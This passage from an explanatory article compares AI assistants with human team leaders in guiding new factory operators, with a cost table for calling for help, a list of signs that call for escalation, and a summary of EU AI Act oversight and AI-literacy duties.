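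Experienced staff could also spot advice that a beginner who asked only Claude might have followed. For example, a security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something from a talented junior.

Anthropic acknowledges that the answers were not anonymous and that enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part. It also sells the product. Nobody tested whether junior staff learned faster. Programmers can often check an answer by running the code, which costs much less than a bad run on an extruder.

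### What a supervisor adds

Suppose the pressure in an extruder is rising and a new operator asks the system how to lower it. The system recommends more heat in zone three and explains that warmer plastic flows more easily. But the pressure is rising because a filter is slowly clogging.

A good team leader would probably start by asking when someone last changed the filter. The explanation answers the newcomer's question, but it was the wrong question to ask. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly describe how the best support agents ask more questions before they settle on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. Software can do part of this. In the first detergent trial, the simulated assistant asked for details the operator had left out. A chatbot for the extruder could ask about the filter if its designers had linked filters to pressure or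 its data showed the link.

The team leader can also walk up to the machine and hear a worn bearing or smell scorched plastic, neither of which the sensors record. At the detergent factories, an operator once got a stopped line moving again by pouring water over a canister, which no manual mentioned. Other operators said that some faults have no error code and that mechanical problems are hard to put into words. Photographs would help with these, but the newcomer has to know what to photograph.

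Someone who has worked with a newcomer for a few weeks knows what the newcomer already understands. They can let the newcomer try first, or notice when the newcomer nods only out of politeness. A chatbot can simplify its answer on request, but people who have misunderstood something rarely know to ask.

A team leader who says "go ahead" also shares the blame if the batch fails. A newcomer who confirms a recommendation from software has no such protection, and Kernan Freire and colleagues ask who is accountable when the wrong advice originally came from another worker's report. A plant could promise not to blame anyone who follows the system within set limits, which would be fair to newcomers but would also give them a reason to confirm every recommendation.

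Team leaders also learn from calls for help what is going wrong across the plant. Suppose ten operators each have trouble with the same type of heater once a fortnight. The team leader gets about five calls a week and soon orders new heaters. If the operators all ask the system instead, each sees only a small problem that the software helps fix, and nobody replaces the heaters. A weekly list of the most common questions, without names, would restore much of this information and might be more complete than the team leader's memory. At one detergent factory, operators documented problems so poorly that a manager said there was no good overview of them.

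### Supervisors are scarce and make mistakes

This comparison assumes a good supervisor with enough time, and many newcomers do not have one. At the software company, managers met each agent once a week but could review only a small fraction of the agent's chats. They often pointed out a poor number, such as the agent's average time per chat, without explaining how to improve it. The tool gave specific suggestions while the agent could still use them.

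Supervisors and experienced colleagues can also be wrong, or disagree. An operator at the detergent factories said that the standard working instructions dated from 2003 or 2004. Managers wanted everyone to follow one best practice, while some experienced operators insisted on setting the line their own way. A newcomer who asks several of them may get different answers, with no record of how often each has worked. Records of similar past runs could settle some of these disagreements.

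One operator valued the assistant because it would keep experts' knowledge available after they retired, but somebody has to write that knowledge down and keep it current. Another operator said the system becomes useless if nobody updates it, and the factories' existing reporting tool often went unused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even the best agents followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, and they warn that these agents may have worked out fewer new solutions from which later versions could learn. A plant where newcomers stop asking senior operators could have the same problem, because people often put what they know into words only when someone asks.

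A newcomer on a night shift may have no supervisor to ask and have to choose between relying on the system and guessing. The system's explanation can be useful then, even if a good team leader would explain things better.

### When to call someone anyway

The value of a call depends on how much better the team leader's judgement is likely to be. The extruder system from the earlier examples is wrong most often with a new supplier's material. Suppose bad settings cost €200 in scrap, a call costs €20 in working time, and 5% of settings are still wrong after the team leader checks them.

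| Material | Wrong without a call | Wrong after a call | Scrap saved per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5% | 5% | €0 |
| Recycled | 25% | 5% | €40 |
| New supplier | 45% | 5% | €80 |

During the day, the newcomer should call about both recycled material and the new supplier's material. If a call costs €60 at night because the line has to wait, it is worth making only for the new supplier's material. This calculation leaves out what the newcomer learns from the conversation, which would be a reason to call more often in the first few months.

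Some situations call for a person whatever the average figures are:

- Someone could get hurt or the machine could be damaged. The operator should stop the machine first if necessary.
- The explanation contradicts what the operator can see, hear or measure.
- The operator has followed the advice and the pressure has not changed as predicted.
- The system has few or no similar past runs to go on.
- A fault returns after the system's remedy seemed to have fixed it.

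Newcomers often cannot tell whether a stated reason makes sense, but they can recognise most of these signs with little knowledge of extrusion. The plant has to make clear that calling for help in these cases is part of the job, or newcomers may hesitate for the same reasons as before.

### The legal duty of competence

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand what the systems can and cannot do, notice malfunctions and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* explains that a company using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A newcomer who depends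 on the system because they do not yet know the process would be unlikely to qualify.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are regulated products or safety components of such products.

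Software that only recommends extruder settings to improve quality will probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The amended Act does not count systems used only to optimise performance or control quality as safety components, unless a malfunction would endanger health or safety. It also leaves AI in machinery largely to the machinery regulation, to which the European Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028.

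A more general duty already covers ordinary decision-support systems. Companies that use AI must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, considering what people already know and how they will use the system. The law does not require companies to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.
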